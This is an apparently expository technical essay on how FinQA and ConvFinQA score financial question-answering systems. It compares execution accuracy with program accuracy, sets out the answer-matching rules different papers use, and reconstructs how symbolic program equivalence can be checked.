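# Program accuracy and execution accuracy in FinQA and ConvFinQA

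## The datasets, their programs and the two scores

FinQA and ConvFinQA are datasets of questions about company financial reports. Researchers use them to test whether a computer system can pick the right figures out of a report and calculate with them. Every question that needs a calculation comes with a short program that sets out the calculation step by step in a small purpose-built language. The system being tested also writes a program. *Execution accuracy* measures whether running that program gives the right result, and *program accuracy* measures whether the program is equivalent to the one in the dataset. Systems usually score somewhat higher on execution accuracy. The difference could mean that execution accuracy is too generous or that program accuracy is too harsh, and it isn't obvious which.

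### FinQA

*FINQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presented 8,281 questions on the earnings reports of S&P 500 companies from 1999 to 2019. The team hired eleven US-based finance professionals, such as certified accountants and MBAs, through the freelancing platform UpWork to write the questions. Working from a single report page, each annotator wrote a question meaningful in financial analysis, wrote a program to answer it, and marked the sentences and table rows that hold the necessary information.

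To keep the pages fairly simple, the FinQA team dropped every page with more than one table, and tables with over 20 rows or complicated nesting. The table alone holds the needed information for 62.43% of the questions, the text alone does for 23.42%, and the remaining 14.15% need both. The published split has 6,251 questions for training, 883 for validation and 1,147 for testing, and no report appears in more than one part.

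Researchers call the annotator's program the *gold program*, where "gold" means a reference answer. Each question has one gold program of at most five steps. Of these programs, 59.10% have one step, 32.71% have two, and 8.19% have three or more. Two competent people therefore have little room to differ in method on most questions, though they can still differ over which numbers to use.

### The program language

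The programs are written in a domain-specific language (DSL), a language built for one narrow purpose. It has ten operations, six of them mathematical: `add`, `subtract`, `multiply`, `divide`, `exp` (the first number raised to the power of the second) and `greater` (whether the first number is larger than the second, answered yes or no). The other four, `table-sum`, `table-average`, `table-max` and `table-min`, each work on a whole table row. Division accounts for 45.29% of the operations in the dataset and subtraction for 28.20%, which fits the heavy use of ratios and changes over time in financial analysis.

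The inputs to an operation are its *arguments*. A mathematical operation takes numbers from the report or the result of an earlier step, and a table operation takes the name of a row. The annotator refers to the result of an earlier step with a *step reference*, writing `#0` for the first step, `#1` for the second, and so on. The language also supplies some numbers as *constants*, such as `const_1000` and `const_3`.

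One question from the dataset shows how the pieces fit together. A company has a senior credit facility of $1.4 billion, and the question is what percentage of it the revolving credit facility makes up. The revolving facility is 945.5, in millions. The gold program is:

`multiply(1.4, const_1000), divide(945.5, #0)`

1. The first step multiplies 1.4 by 1,000. The result, 1,400, is the senior facility in millions, and `#0` now stands for it.
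2. The second step divides 945.5 by `#0`, that is, by 1,400. The result is about 0.675, or 67.5%.

For this question, FinQANet, the baseline system that Chen and colleagues trained on the dataset, produced `divide(945.5, const_1000)`, which equals 0.9455. The system converted a unit but didn't divide by the size of the facility, so it fails on both scores.

Constants are commonly used to convert units or to supply a number that a question only implies. For example, the gold program for a three-year average of "dilutive securities" (instruments that could add to a company's share count) is `add(2.1, 0.7), add(#0, 0.1), divide(#1, const_3)`. The steps give 2.8, then 2.9, then about 0.967. The 3 doesn't appear in the report, so the annotator had to infer it from the number of years.

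### ConvFinQA

A year later, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) turned this material into dialogue in *CONVFINQA*. ConvFinQA has 14,115 questions across 3,892 conversations, and a later question may make sense only with the earlier ones. The DSL is the same, although the ConvFinQA paper lists only the six mathematical operations.

ConvFinQA split multi-step FinQA programs into single steps, each of which became one turn of a conversation. Where a step introduced a new number, extra turns asking for that number were inserted at random. Of the resulting conversations, 2,715 each came from one FinQA question. The other 1,177 each combined two FinQA questions about the same report, with the turns for one placed after the turns for the other. Annotators with finance backgrounds then wrote the question for each turn. They could skip a turn that made the conversation unnatural, or discard the whole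 conversation.

One of the resulting conversations is about share-based compensation. The opening question is what it cost in 2010 (18.1), and the next is what the income tax benefit was (−6.3). The user then wants the sum of the two, for which the program is `add(18.1, -6.3)`, or 11.8. The same sum for 2009 is `add(14.6, -5.2)`, or 9.4. Last comes the change in that sum from 2009 to 2010:

`add(18.1, -6.3), add(14.6, -5.2), subtract(#0, #1)`

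The result is 2.4. This final program recomputes both sums from the figures in the report, even though the conversation has already produced them. `#0` and `#1` refer to steps in the same program, not to answers from earlier turns.

The first two turns of that conversation are *number-selection* questions, which the system answers by reading a single number from the report, with no operation. Number-selection questions make up 34.73% of ConvFinQA. Another 35.10% of questions have one-step programs, 25.41% have two-step programs, and the rest have longer ones.

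On a number-selection turn, the system only has to pick a number, with no calculation, so execution accuracy and program accuracy can hardly differ. About a third of ConvFinQA consists of such turns, which makes the gap between the two scores smaller over the whole dataset. If the scores differed by 3 percentage points on the questions that need a calculation and not at all on the others, they would differ by about 2 points overall. A small difference on ConvFinQA is therefore weaker evidence that the scores agree than the same difference on FinQA would be.

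### Defining the two scores

Execution accuracy is the share of questions on which the system's program, once executed, gives the gold result. Program accuracy is the share on which the system's program is equivalent to the gold program. For $N$ questions, write $p_k$ for the system's program on question $k$, $g_k$ for the gold program and $r_k$ for the gold result. Then

$$\text{execution accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\mathrm{run}(p_k)=r_k], \qquad \text{program accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[p_k\equiv g_k]$$

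where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Nearly all the difficulty sits in the two signs $=$ and $\equiv$.

For the equivalence sign, Chen and colleagues replace all the arguments in a program with symbols and ask whether the two symbolic programs are mathematically equivalent. They illustrate this with a pair of programs. One is `add(a1, a2), add(a3, a4), subtract(#0, #1)`. The other starts with `a4` plus `a3`, then works out `a1` plus `a2`, and finally subtracts its first sum from its second.

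Both work out to $(a_1+a_2)-(a_3+a_4)$, so they count as the same program even though their steps are in a different order. Program accuracy as defined here therefore doesn't require an exact copy of the reference program. In the credit-facility question, a system could convert the smaller amount to billions and leave the larger one alone, using `divide(945.5, const_1000), divide(#0, 1.4)`. This is equivalent to $945.5 / (1.4 \times 1{,}000)$, so it should get full credit under this definition.

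Two programs that are the same expression over the same arguments give the same result. So, errors in the stored results aside, a question that counts towards program accuracy also counts towards execution accuracy. The two scores therefore disagree almost entirely on questions where the result is right but the program does not match. The *score gap*, which is execution accuracy minus program accuracy in percentage points, is in effect the share of such questions.

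Some later papers define these scores differently. *Retrieval-Augmented Chain-of-Thought in Semi-structured Domains* (2023) describes program accuracy as a check on whether the output program and the gold program evaluate to the same answer, which is the original definition of execution accuracy. In *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026), execution accuracy on ConvFinQA counts a conversation as correct only if every turn in it is correct. This is a much harder test than the original, which scores each question separately. The paper reports the original kind of score as "turn-level accuracy". ConvFinQA conversations have 3.67 questions on average, so a system that got 90% of turns right, with independent errors, would answer every question correctly in only about 68% of conversations of that length.

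Both scores remain in use. *Generalizing Numerical Reasoning in Table Data through Operation Sketches and Self-Supervised Learning* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) compares models by execution accuracy in its main results, but uses program accuracy to show how badly a model trained on one financial dataset does on another. *Unlocking Data Value in Finance* (2026) reports a single accuracy figure per dataset for one of its models, 72.1% on FinQA and 80.2% on ConvFinQA. Comparing such figures requires knowing what each one measures.

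### Why there are two scores, and what their inventors thought of them

On earlier datasets of numerical questions, such as DROP (questions on Wikipedia passages) and MathQA (maths word problems), systems were evaluated only by their final results. Chen and colleagues thought this insufficient for finance, where applications generally need to be much more explainable and transparent, so they published gold programs and proposed program accuracy. Their argument is plausible, since an analyst who receives the figure 67.5% from a system will want to know which numbers were divided, and can't rely on a system for the next report if it reached a correct figure through a nonsensical calculation.

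Program accuracy requires more than a visible calculation, though, because the calculation must be equivalent to one particular expert's. Right after defining the scores, Chen and colleagues warn that program accuracy tends to produce false negatives, because some questions may have multiple correct programs, and that execution accuracy tends to overestimate performance, because a model sometimes reaches the correct answer by chance. They don't estimate how often either happens.

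Their formal statement of the task sits awkwardly with program accuracy. For a report with text $E$ and table $T$, and a question $Q$, they write the probability of the answer $A$ as

$$P(A\mid T,E,Q)=\sum_i P(G_i\mid T,E,Q)$$

where $\{G_i\}$ is "all the correct programs to evaluate to the answer". The sum runs over every correct program, while program accuracy checks the output against one. Suppose a system produces one correct program with probability 0.5, and with probability 0.3 another correct program that reaches the same answer by a route that is not equivalent. By the formula it answers correctly with probability 0.8. Its expected program accuracy on that question is 0.5 or 0.3, depending on which of the two routes the annotator happened to write down.

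The ConvFinQA paper gives nearly the same formula but describes the set as "all the possible programs to evaluate to the correct answer". Read literally, this includes programs that reach the right number by luck, so the formula describes execution accuracy. The phrasing may just be loose, but under either wording, the task as stated doesn't match what program accuracy measures.

On the remaining, disputed questions, the result is right but the program does not match. On some of them the system has found a *valid derivation*, a calculation that answers the question for the right reasons, and program accuracy wrongly rejects it. On others the system has written a *spurious program*, which reaches the gold result by reasoning that doesn't answer the question, and execution accuracy wrongly accepts it. The score gap includes both kinds. The finance professionals who answered a sample of FinQA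 questions for Chen and colleagues also did worse on program accuracy than on execution accuracy. The evidence has to show how often each score is right when the two disagree.

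## How executed results are compared

Execution accuracy measures whether running a program gives the right number, but the same number can be written in several ways. A fall of 6.43% might appear as −0.0643, −6.43% or −0.06. Researchers have used different rules to decide which of these equal the reference, so "execution accuracy" refers to a family of rules. Some evaluations that report a comparable score don't execute a program.

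### Running programs in FinQA's own language

The official FinQA evaluator takes a file of predicted programs, runs each one, and compares the result with the gold result in the dataset, so it can't score a system that outputs only a number. The predicted and gold programs use the same ten operations, none of which rounds a number or adds a percent sign, so many formatting differences never arise. The gold result is stored to a limited number of decimal places, so both results must be rounded the same way before they are tested for equality.

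For yes/no questions, the `greater` operation returns "yes" or "no", which must also match the stored answer. A wrong program is most likely to be marked correct by chance on these questions, because any two numbers in the right order give the right answer. This can't have much effect on the overall score, because `greater` and the five other less common operations together make up only about 6% of the operations in FinQA.

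A malformed program has no result, so it can't be correct. Chen and colleagues prevented this in FinQANet by blocking, at each step of generating the program, every token that would break the grammar. A general-purpose language model that writes the same notation without this constraint can get a question wrong because of a missing bracket, even if its reasoning was correct.

The equality test also wrongly rejects some correct percentages. The gold program for the credit-facility question leaves the result as 0.675, but other gold programs multiply by 100. *GPT-3 Models are Few-Shot Financial Reasoners* (Salles de Padua, Qureshi and Karakaplan, 2023) quotes one from FinQA, `multiply(divide(60, 243), const_100)`, which gives about 24.7 rather than 0.247. A system can't reliably determine which convention the annotator followed, and a correct answer in the other convention fails on execution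 accuracy.

In at least one case, the annotator's own answer fails the official comparison. For a FinQA question about interest expense in 2009, the annotator divided 100 by 100, recorded the result as "1%", then divided 3.8 by that and recorded 380. Executing the program gives 1 for the first step and 3.8 for the second. The dataset holds both 380 and 3.8, and the comparison uses 3.8.

### Scoring Python programs and written answers

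Large language models often answer in prose or in an ordinary programming language, so comparing their results required new rules. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) had Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, answer questions with short Python programs that an interpreter then ran. They compared this with chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in prose and does the arithmetic itself.

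For chain-of-thought answers on FinQA they relaxed the comparison, since language models can't calculate precisely with large numbers or many decimals. They used Python's `math.isclose` function with a relative tolerance of 0.001. For a predicted value $\hat y$ and a gold result $y$, this accepts the answer if

$$|\hat y-y|\le 0.001\times\max(|\hat y|,|y|)$$

If the gold result is 1,400, any answer from about 1,398.6 to 1,401.4 passes. According to the design notes for Python's function, a nonzero number is never close to its own negative or to zero under a relative tolerance. So if the gold result is 0 because a figure didn't change between two years, an answer of 0.0001 fails.

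This tolerance applied only to the chain-of-thought answers. With Codex, they still scored 40.4%, compared with 64.5% for the Python programs, so the tolerance can't explain the programs' advantage and may have made it look smaller than it was.

The released code compares answers with a function named `finqa_equal`, whose settings depend on the kind of answer. The script *run_finqa_direct.py*, where the model answers without a program, calls `finqa_equal(prediction, answer, True, True)`. The script for conversations, *run_convfinqa.py*, executes Python and calls `finqa_equal(prediction, answer, False)`. The two `True` settings most likely allow for percentage scale and small numerical differences. The first script has to allow for percentages because the sample answers in its prompt include −30.3% and 52.8%, and FinQA often stores such results as fractions.

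Yes/no answers cause trouble in both scripts:

- In *run_finqa_direct.py*, if the reply has no number and doesn't contain "yes" or "true", the code looks for the letters "no" anywhere in it. The reply "cannot be determined" contains those letters, in "cannot", so the code records it as "no". If the gold answer is "no", a refusal to answer gets full credit.
- In *run_convfinqa.py*, the code turns a result into a decimal number before it checks for yes or no. A Python program that correctly returns `True` ends up as 1.0, and the later line that would convert `True` to "yes" never applies. Unless `finqa_equal` itself treats 1.0 as "yes", the code marks a correct answer wrong.

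Both scripts can also sample 30 replies to a question and score only the most common answer. In the conversation script, several different Python programs may produce that answer. Execution accuracy is still well defined, but program accuracy isn't unless someone chooses which of those programs to score. The vote also depends on rounding, since 0.0643 and 0.064304 count as different answers.

Chen, Ma and colleagues say that they used the official evaluation script for ConvFinQA, but the released code uses `finqa_equal`. The two may well agree on most questions. A bigger difference is that *run_convfinqa.py* requests an answer only to the last question in each conversation, while the original score covers every question, including the easy ones that need no calculation.

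### Exact match without a program

Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023), in *BloombergGPT*, tested a 50-billion-parameter language model that Bloomberg had trained largely on financial text. On the public development set of ConvFinQA, the model generated each answer directly, so it had to do the arithmetic itself. An answer counted as correct only if it exactly matched the reference answer.

The model got help from the conversation, because the team added the gold answer to what it could see after each turn. On the last question of the share-based compensation conversation, for example, the model already has the two sums, 11.8 and 9.4, and only has to find the difference. The earlier answers also show the expected format, which should reduce rejections over percent signs. In *run_convfinqa.py*, by contrast, the model sees the earlier questions without their answers.

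Exact match is a strict rule for comparing numbers, but here it was applied to an easier task. It also doesn't show how the model reached a number, so a correct guess of 2.4 gets the same score as a calculated 2.4.

### Tolerance bands

Salles de Padua and colleagues kept exact match as their main score for GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and added a second measure of how many answers came close. They looked at every tolerance from 1% to 200%, in steps of 1%, as a rough indication of whether the model had understood the task. For $n$ test questions, write $r_i=\hat y_i/y_i$ for the ratio of the answer to the gold result on question $i$. At a tolerance $X$, the measure they print amounts to

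$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbf{1}[r_i\le 1+X]+\mathbf{1}[1/r_i\le 1+X]\Big)$$ The first condition limits how far an answer can be above the gold result, and the second limits how far it can be below.

The plus sign can't be intentional. If both values are positive, an answer that is too low makes $\hat y/y$ less than 1 and so always meets the first condition, while an answer that is too high always meets the second. Every answer scores at least 1 and a perfect answer scores 2, so the accuracy can never fall below 100%. The paper reports values as low as 25%, so the team must have computed something else.

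The measure works if an answer counts only when both conditions hold. For values of the same sign, this means

$$\frac{1}{1+X}\le\frac{\hat y}{y}\le 1+X$$

At a tolerance of 20%, the answer can be between 0.833 and 1.2 times the gold result. At 200%, it can be between one third of the gold result and three times the gold result.

Even if both conditions are required, an answer with the opposite sign from the gold result passes at any tolerance, because the ratio and its inverse are both negative. For example, an answer of minus one million would pass for a gold result of 1. The formula needs a separate check that the signs agree. The code may have included one, although the printed formula doesn't.

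The choice of tolerance made a large difference to the results:

| What GPT-3 had to do | Exact match | Within 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Answer from the full report page | 5% | 25% |
| Answer from selected facts | 20% | 60% |
| Write a program from selected facts, run by a calculator | 50% | 65% |

Each experiment used 20 test questions, so one question changes accuracy by 5 percentage points. The exact figures are therefore unreliable, but the pattern is plausible. With selected facts, the tolerance adds 40 points when GPT-3 does the arithmetic and only 15 when a calculator does. Many of the near misses without a calculator were probably arithmetic errors. Using a calculator removes those errors and leaves mostly wrong programs, whose results are less likely to be close to the correct answer.

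### One question under each rule

A question from the FinQA paper shows how far the rules can disagree. A company had 762 thousand non-vested shares in 2009 and 713 thousand in 2010, with an average fair value of $42 in both years. The question asks for the percentage change in their total fair value. The gold program is

`multiply(762, 42), multiply(713, 42), subtract(#1, #0), divide(#2, #0)`

The total falls from 32,004 to 29,946, a change of −2,058. Dividing this change by 32,004 gives −0.064304, which rounds to −0.0643 at either four or five decimal places.

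Suppose the reference answer is −0.0643 and four systems answer −0.0643, −6.43%, 6.43% and −0.06. The third might have written that the value "fell by 6.43%", with the scorer extracting only the number. In the table, the scorer drops the percent sign without dividing by 100. Under the official rule, each answer is the value a program returned. The verdicts for `finqa_equal` assume that its settings do what they appear to do.

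| Rule | −0.0643 | −6.43% | 6.43% | −0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official FinQA comparison | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| Exact match of a written answer | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| `math.isclose`, tolerance 0.001 | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| `finqa_equal`, direct-answer settings | accept | accept | reject | accept only if it rounds first |
| Both printed conditions, tolerance 20% | accept | reject | accept | accept |

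If the scorer converts percentages to fractions before comparing, −6.43% passes under every rule. Without that step, the last rule rejects −6.43 because it is 100 times too large, but accepts 6.43, which is just as large and also has the wrong sign.

Execution accuracy's strict rules also reject some answers that most readers would accept. A looser tolerance fixes some of these errors, but it also accepts some answers reached by faulty reasoning. Suppose a system calculates a percentage change by dividing by the 2010 value instead of the 2009 value, a common mistake, and gets −49/713, or −0.0687. On the two-condition measure, this is 6.9% away from the gold result, whereas the correctly reasoned but rounded −0.06 is 7.2% away, so any tolerance wide enough to accept the rounded answer also accepts the mistake.

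This happens with other numbers too. At a 20% tolerance, dividing by the wrong year's value passes whenever the true change is a rise of up to 20% or a fall of up to 16.7%, which includes many ordinary year-on-year changes. Accepting answers at 100 times the reference correctly accepts −6.43%, but it would also accept $380 million where the answer is $3.8 million, unless the scorer checks that the question asks for a percentage.

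### Comparing scores from different papers

Recent evaluations use different rules. The three 2026 papers described earlier report three different kinds of score. The undated documentation of the FinLLM leaderboard, which ranks language models on financial tasks, lists exact match as the main measure for FinQA. A score's name doesn't specify whether −6.43% counts as a match for −0.0643.

Scores can be compared when the same rule produced them, as is usually the case within one paper. Comparing scores across papers is risky. BloombergGPT scored 43.41% on ConvFinQA, and Codex with Python programs scored 64.6%. The 21-point gap reflects differences in the models, in whether the model or a Python interpreter did the arithmetic, in whether earlier answers were visible, and in how the scorer compared numbers. Wu and colleagues left the published results of custom-built systems out of their comparison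 because the evaluation set-ups differed, which seems right.

Moving from exact equality to a tolerance of 0.001 should change scores little when an interpreter does the calculation, but more when a model does it in prose. The percentage convention could change scores a great deal in either case, because ratios and percentage changes are so common in FinQA. The safest way to compare results scored under different rules is to rescore the original outputs under one rule.

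Accepting rounded or rescaled results raises execution accuracy but leaves program accuracy unchanged. This widens the gap between the two scores even when the programs are the same, so a gap measured under a lenient rule can't be compared with one from the official evaluator.

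## How two programs are judged equivalent

Program accuracy depends on what Chen and colleagues mean by "mathematically equivalent" programs. Their definition replaces the arguments with symbols. Anyone implementing it must decide whether a number that appears in two columns of a table, such as 42, is one argument or two, how to handle a number that the system uses but the gold program doesn't contain, and how a computer should establish that two formulas are equivalent.

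The paper defines equivalence and gives one example pair, but it doesn't give a procedure for testing equivalence. The algorithm below is a reconstruction that supplies the missing steps in the most straightforward way, and the released evaluator may differ in the details.

### The check as an algorithm

The official evaluator receives each prediction as a list of tokens. Each step has four tokens: the operation with its opening bracket, two arguments, and the closing bracket.

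1. **Parse.** Split both programs into steps. The prediction fails if it breaks the grammar or refers to a step that comes later in the program.
2. **Assign symbols.** Go through the gold program and give each distinct argument a symbol. Constants such as `const_1000` are arguments, so they get symbols too. Step references don't, because they stand for calculations.
3. **Treat each table operation as one symbol.** The argument of `table-average` is a row name, so there are no individual numbers for the algebra to work on.
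4. **Translate the prediction.** Use the same symbols for the same arguments. If the prediction has an argument that the gold program lacks, it fails.
5. **Unfold.** Start from the last step of each program and replace every step reference with the calculation it stands for, until one expression is left.
6. **Simplify and compare.** Pass both expressions to a computer algebra system, which is software that manipulates formulas, and check whether the simplified forms are the same.

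The unfolding can be written as a recursion. Let $s(v)$ be the symbol for argument $v$, and let step $j$ apply the operation $\circ_j$ to the inputs $x_j$ and $y_j$. Then

$$E(v)=s(v),\qquad E(\#j)=E(x_j)\circ_j E(y_j)$$

For a program with $n$ steps, numbered from zero, the expression to compare is $E(\#(n-1))$. The FinQA files also store each gold program in a nested form, with one operation inside another. This is the same expression before symbols replace the numbers.

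The ConvFinQA question about share-based compensation happens to have the same shape as the example pair in the FinQA paper, so it can serve as a test. Its gold program is `add(18.1, -6.3), add(14.6, -5.2), subtract(#0, #1)`. Suppose that a system writes

`add(-5.2, 14.6), add(18.1, -6.3), subtract(#1, #0)`

The four numbers of the gold program become $a_1$ to $a_4$, in order of appearance. Its last step subtracts `#1` from `#0`, which expands to $(a_1+a_2)-(a_3+a_4)$. The prediction's last step subtracts `#0` from `#1`, where `#0` is $a_4+a_3$ and `#1` is $a_1+a_2$, so it expands to $(a_1+a_2)-(a_4+a_3)$.

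The system computed the two sums in the opposite order, so it numbered them differently. Unfolding removes both differences because it eliminates the labels `#0` and `#1`. The only remaining difference is the swapped pair in the second bracket, which the algebra system removes by simplifying both expressions to $a_1+a_2-a_3-a_4$.

### Why the check uses symbols

Replacing numbers with symbols prevents two different calculations from matching just because they happen to give the same result. For example, $2+2$ and $2\times2$ both equal 4, but they become $a+a$ and $a^2$, which are different expressions. Similarly, `exp(2, 4)` and `exp(4, 2)` both equal 16, but they become $a^b$ and $b^a$.

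More formally, each program defines a function of its arguments. If $f_p$ is the function for the prediction and $f_g$ the one for the gold program, execution accuracy checks only whether

$$f_p(v_1,\dots,v_m)=f_g(v_1,\dots,v_m)$$

for the particular numbers $v_1,\dots,v_m$ in the report (up to rounding). Program accuracy requires the two functions to agree for all values at which both are defined. This is a much stronger condition, although it only concerns the formula. It doesn't test whether the formula answers the question.

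### Number values and table cells

The format of the predictions practically forces the evaluator to assign each symbol to a number rather than to a place in the report. A system that divides 8.1 by 56.0 submits the tokens `8.1` and `56.0`, with nothing to indicate which cells or sentences they came from. If a number appears twice on the page, the evaluator can't determine which occurrence the system used.

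This matters for the question about non-vested shares, where the average fair value was $42 in both years. The gold program is

`multiply(762, 42), multiply(713, 42), subtract(#1, #0), divide(#2, #0)`

and FinQANet predicted `subtract(713, 762), divide(#0, 762)`. Write $a$ for 762, $b$ for 42 and $c$ for 713. The gold program becomes

$$\frac{cb-ab}{ab}=\frac{b(c-a)}{ab}=\frac{c-a}{a}$$

which is exactly the predicted expression. With symbols for numbers, the two programs are equivalent. With symbols for cells, they aren't, because the two 42s would be $b_1$ and $b_2$, and $(cb_2-ab_1)/(ab_1)$ equals the prediction only if the fair value didn't change.

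Oddly, Chen and colleagues present this prediction as an error case, to illustrate the difficulty of four-step reasoning. It can't be an execution error, because both programs give −0.0643. If they drew their error cases from the programs that failed the program check, then that check can't have worked exactly as reconstructed here. Perhaps the algebra system didn't cancel the 42. Alternatively, someone reading the outputs may have seen a two-step program next to a four-step one and classed it as wrong. One example isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

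A checker that assigns symbols to numbers must still compare the numbers either as text, which makes `56` and `56.0` different arguments, or as values, which makes them the same.

Either way, the minus sign is part of the number. The gold program for another FinQA question, on the net change in a company's tax positions, starts with `add(53818, -36528)`. Writing `subtract(53818, 36528)` gives the same result, but the check as reconstructed here rejects it because 36528 isn't an argument of the gold program.

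Constants also become symbols, so the algebra system has no numeric value for `const_1000`. It can cancel one `const_1000` against another, but it treats multiplying by `const_1000` twice as different from multiplying by `const_1000000` once.

### Extra arguments and unused steps

If a predicted program contains an argument that the gold program lacks, the check can either fail the prediction immediately or give the argument a new symbol. In most cases, both rules give the same result. One FinQA question asks how much of a company's credit lines had been drawn, and the gold program is `subtract(746, 554)`. FinQANet predicted `multiply(554, const_1000000)`. With $a$ for 746, $b$ for 554 and a new symbol $c$ for the constant, the check compares $a-b$ with $bc$. These expressions differ, so the prediction fails under both rules.

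The rules disagree only if the extra argument cancels out. Suppose that the gold program is `divide(a, b)` and a system writes

`multiply(a, const_100), divide(#0, b), divide(#1, const_100)`

The system has multiplied and divided by the same constant, so if the constant is given a new symbol, the expression simplifies to $a/b$. Rejecting the program as soon as it uses a constant missing from the reference program is easier to implement, but it is stricter than the definition, because the two programs are mathematically equivalent.

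A program can pass even if it contains an unused step. For the credit-lines question, a system might write `add(746, 554), subtract(746, 554)`. The last step doesn't refer to the first, so the first never enters the unfolded expression and the program passes. But if the unused step were `divide(746, const_2)`, the result would depend on when the evaluator checks for extra arguments. If it checks every step before unfolding, it rejects the program because of `const_2`. If it translates arguments only as it reaches them during the unfolding, it never reaches the constant and the program passes.

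The paper doesn't mention extra arguments or unused steps. I expect both to be uncommon in systems trained on FinQA, because its gold programs contain no pointless calculations.

### Rewrites that should pass and swaps that must fail

Any change that ordinary algebra permits should leave the verdict alone. In this table, each letter stands for an argument.

| Change | Gold program | Prediction | Verdict |
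|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped inputs to an addition | `add(a, b)` | `add(b, a)` | pass |
| Regrouped sum | `add(a, b), add(#0, c)` | `add(b, c), add(a, #0)` | pass |
| Distribution | `add(a, b), multiply(#0, c)` | `multiply(a, c), multiply(b, c), add(#0, #1)` | pass |
| Division in two stages | `multiply(a, b), divide(c, #0)` | `divide(c, a), divide(#0, b)` | pass |
| Cancellation | `divide(a, b)` | `multiply(a, a), multiply(a, b), divide(#0, #1)` | pass |
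| Swapped inputs to a subtraction | `subtract(a, b)` | `subtract(b, a)` | fail |
| Swapped inputs to a division | `divide(a, b)` | `divide(b, a)` | fail |
| Swapped inputs to a power | `exp(a, b)` | `exp(b, a)` | fail |
| Swapped inputs to a comparison | `greater(a, b)` | `greater(b, a)` | fail |

Addition and multiplication are *commutative* (the order of the inputs doesn't matter) and *associative* (the grouping doesn't matter). Together they make up 20.80% of the operations in FinQA. Subtraction and division, where order matters, make up 73.49%, so the check has to be strict about order most of the time. This strictness is appropriate because mixing up two years is a typical mistake. Chen and colleagues list matching numbers to the wrong years among the main reasoning errors they found in FinQANet's output.

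Two operand swaps can also cancel out. If the gold program computes $(a-b)/(c-d)$ and the system computes $(b-a)/(d-c)$, both differences have the wrong sign but the ratio is the same, so the programs should be judged equivalent.

Comparing programs algebraically can reveal a mistake that a check of the arguments would miss. For example, FinQANet was asked what operating profit would be in 2014 if it grew at the same pace as in 2013. Profit was 2,098 million dollars in 2013 and 2,014 million in 2012, and the gold program is `divide(2098, 2014), multiply(2098, #0)`. FinQANet predicted `divide(2098, 2098), multiply(2098, #0)`, which divides the 2013 profit by itself and so gives no growth. Both programs have the same operations in the same order, and the prediction uses only numbers that appear in the gold program. But if $a$ is 2,098 and $b$ is 2,014, the gold program simplifies to $a^2/b$,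 or about 2,185.5, while the prediction simplifies to $a$.

The prediction in the cancellation row simplifies to $a/b$, but if $a$ is 0, running it requires dividing zero by zero. The program then passes the symbolic check but has no result. This is an exception to the rule that a matching program also gets credit for execution, although it must be very rare.

### Comparing simplified forms

Two expressions can be equal without looking the same after simplification. There is no single simplest form of a formula, and a general-purpose simplifier chooses one by rules of thumb. The documentation for SymPy, an algebra library for Python, has an example of one function in two forms:

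$$\frac{4x^3+21x^2+10x+12}{x^4+5x^3+5x^2+4x}=\frac{2x-1}{x^2+x+1}-\frac{1}{x+4}+\frac{3}{x}$$

The left side is one fraction and the right side is three smaller ones. Both are reasonable ways to write the function, but a program that compares them piece by piece will mark them as different.

Algebra software often provides separate tests for whether two expressions have the same form and whether they are mathematically equal. MathWorks' *Check Symbolic Equations, Inequalities, and Conditional Statements* distinguishes `isequal`, which checks whether two inputs are equal "from a coding perspective", from `isAlways`, which checks whether a condition is always mathematically true. FinQA's definition requires mathematical equality. Comparing two simplified forms tests whether the forms match, so it detects mathematical equality only when the simplifier reduces equal expressions to the same form.

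It is safer to subtract one expression from the other and ask whether the difference reduces to zero. Suppose that the gold program computes $(a-b)/c$ and the system computes $a/c-b/c$. A simplifier might leave both as they are. The difference, put over a common denominator, is

$$\frac{a-b}{c}-\left(\frac{a}{c}-\frac{b}{c}\right)=\frac{a-b-a+b}{c}=0$$

Now it doesn't matter which form the simplifier prefers, because it only has to recognise zero.

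For programs made of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, this test can be made completely reliable. Every such program unfolds to a fraction $P/Q$, where $P$ and $Q$ are polynomials in the symbols. Two fractions $P_1/Q_1$ and $P_2/Q_2$ are equal exactly when

$$P_1Q_2-P_2Q_1=0$$

A computer can multiply out this expression, collect the terms and check whether any remain. Other operations are rare in FinQA, and a table operation can be treated as another symbol, so the method covers nearly every gold program. Comparing forms would be equally reliable if the software first put every fraction into one standard form, with common factors cancelled and terms in a fixed order. It is less reliable with a general simplifier that doesn't guarantee a standard form.

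Powers and comparisons need more care. The rule $(a^b)^c=a^{bc}$ fails for some numbers. For example, with $a=-1$, $b=2$ and $c=\tfrac12$, the left side is 1 and the right side is −1. Software that avoids this error applies the rule only when $a$ is known to be positive, as most figures in a financial report are. The result of `greater` is yes or no, so there is no difference to compute. An evaluator could instead compare the left sides with each other and the right sides with each other, but it would then reject $2a>2b$ as a match for $a>b$.

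If the algebra is sound, a weak simplifier can lower program accuracy but can't raise it, because software that can't show two expressions to be equal reports a mismatch. The effect is probably small, since FinQA programs are short and leave little for a simplifier to get wrong. The earlier step, in which the evaluator decides which arguments are the same, is likely to matter more.

### Matching programs token by token

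A much simpler check compares the two programs as text. The FinLLM Leaderboard documentation describes program accuracy this way, as the percentage of questions where the predicted program "exactly matches" the gold program. Taken literally, this definition is stricter than Chen and colleagues'.

FinQA's example pair of equivalent programs would fail exact matching. Of the twelve tokens in each program, the three operations and three closing brackets agree, but all six arguments differ, including the two step references. Even without regrouping, there are eight ways to write the calculation, and exact matching accepts only one. The two numbers in each addition can go in either order, and so can the two additions.

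The three-year average of dilutive securities can be written in even more ways. A program can start by adding any two of the three numbers, in either order, and then put their sum first or second in the next addition. All twelve resulting programs give the same answer because the order of addition doesn't change the total, but exact matching again accepts only one.

Matching the nested forms would be a little more lenient, because nesting removes the step references and so the order of independent steps no longer matters. Programs with swapped inputs still wouldn't match. For the example pair, matching nested forms accepts two of the eight programs. MWPToolkit, a software library for maths word problems, works with equations that aren't split into steps. Its evaluator takes the predicted and target equations as lists and returns two yes/no results, most likely one for the value and one for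 the equation.

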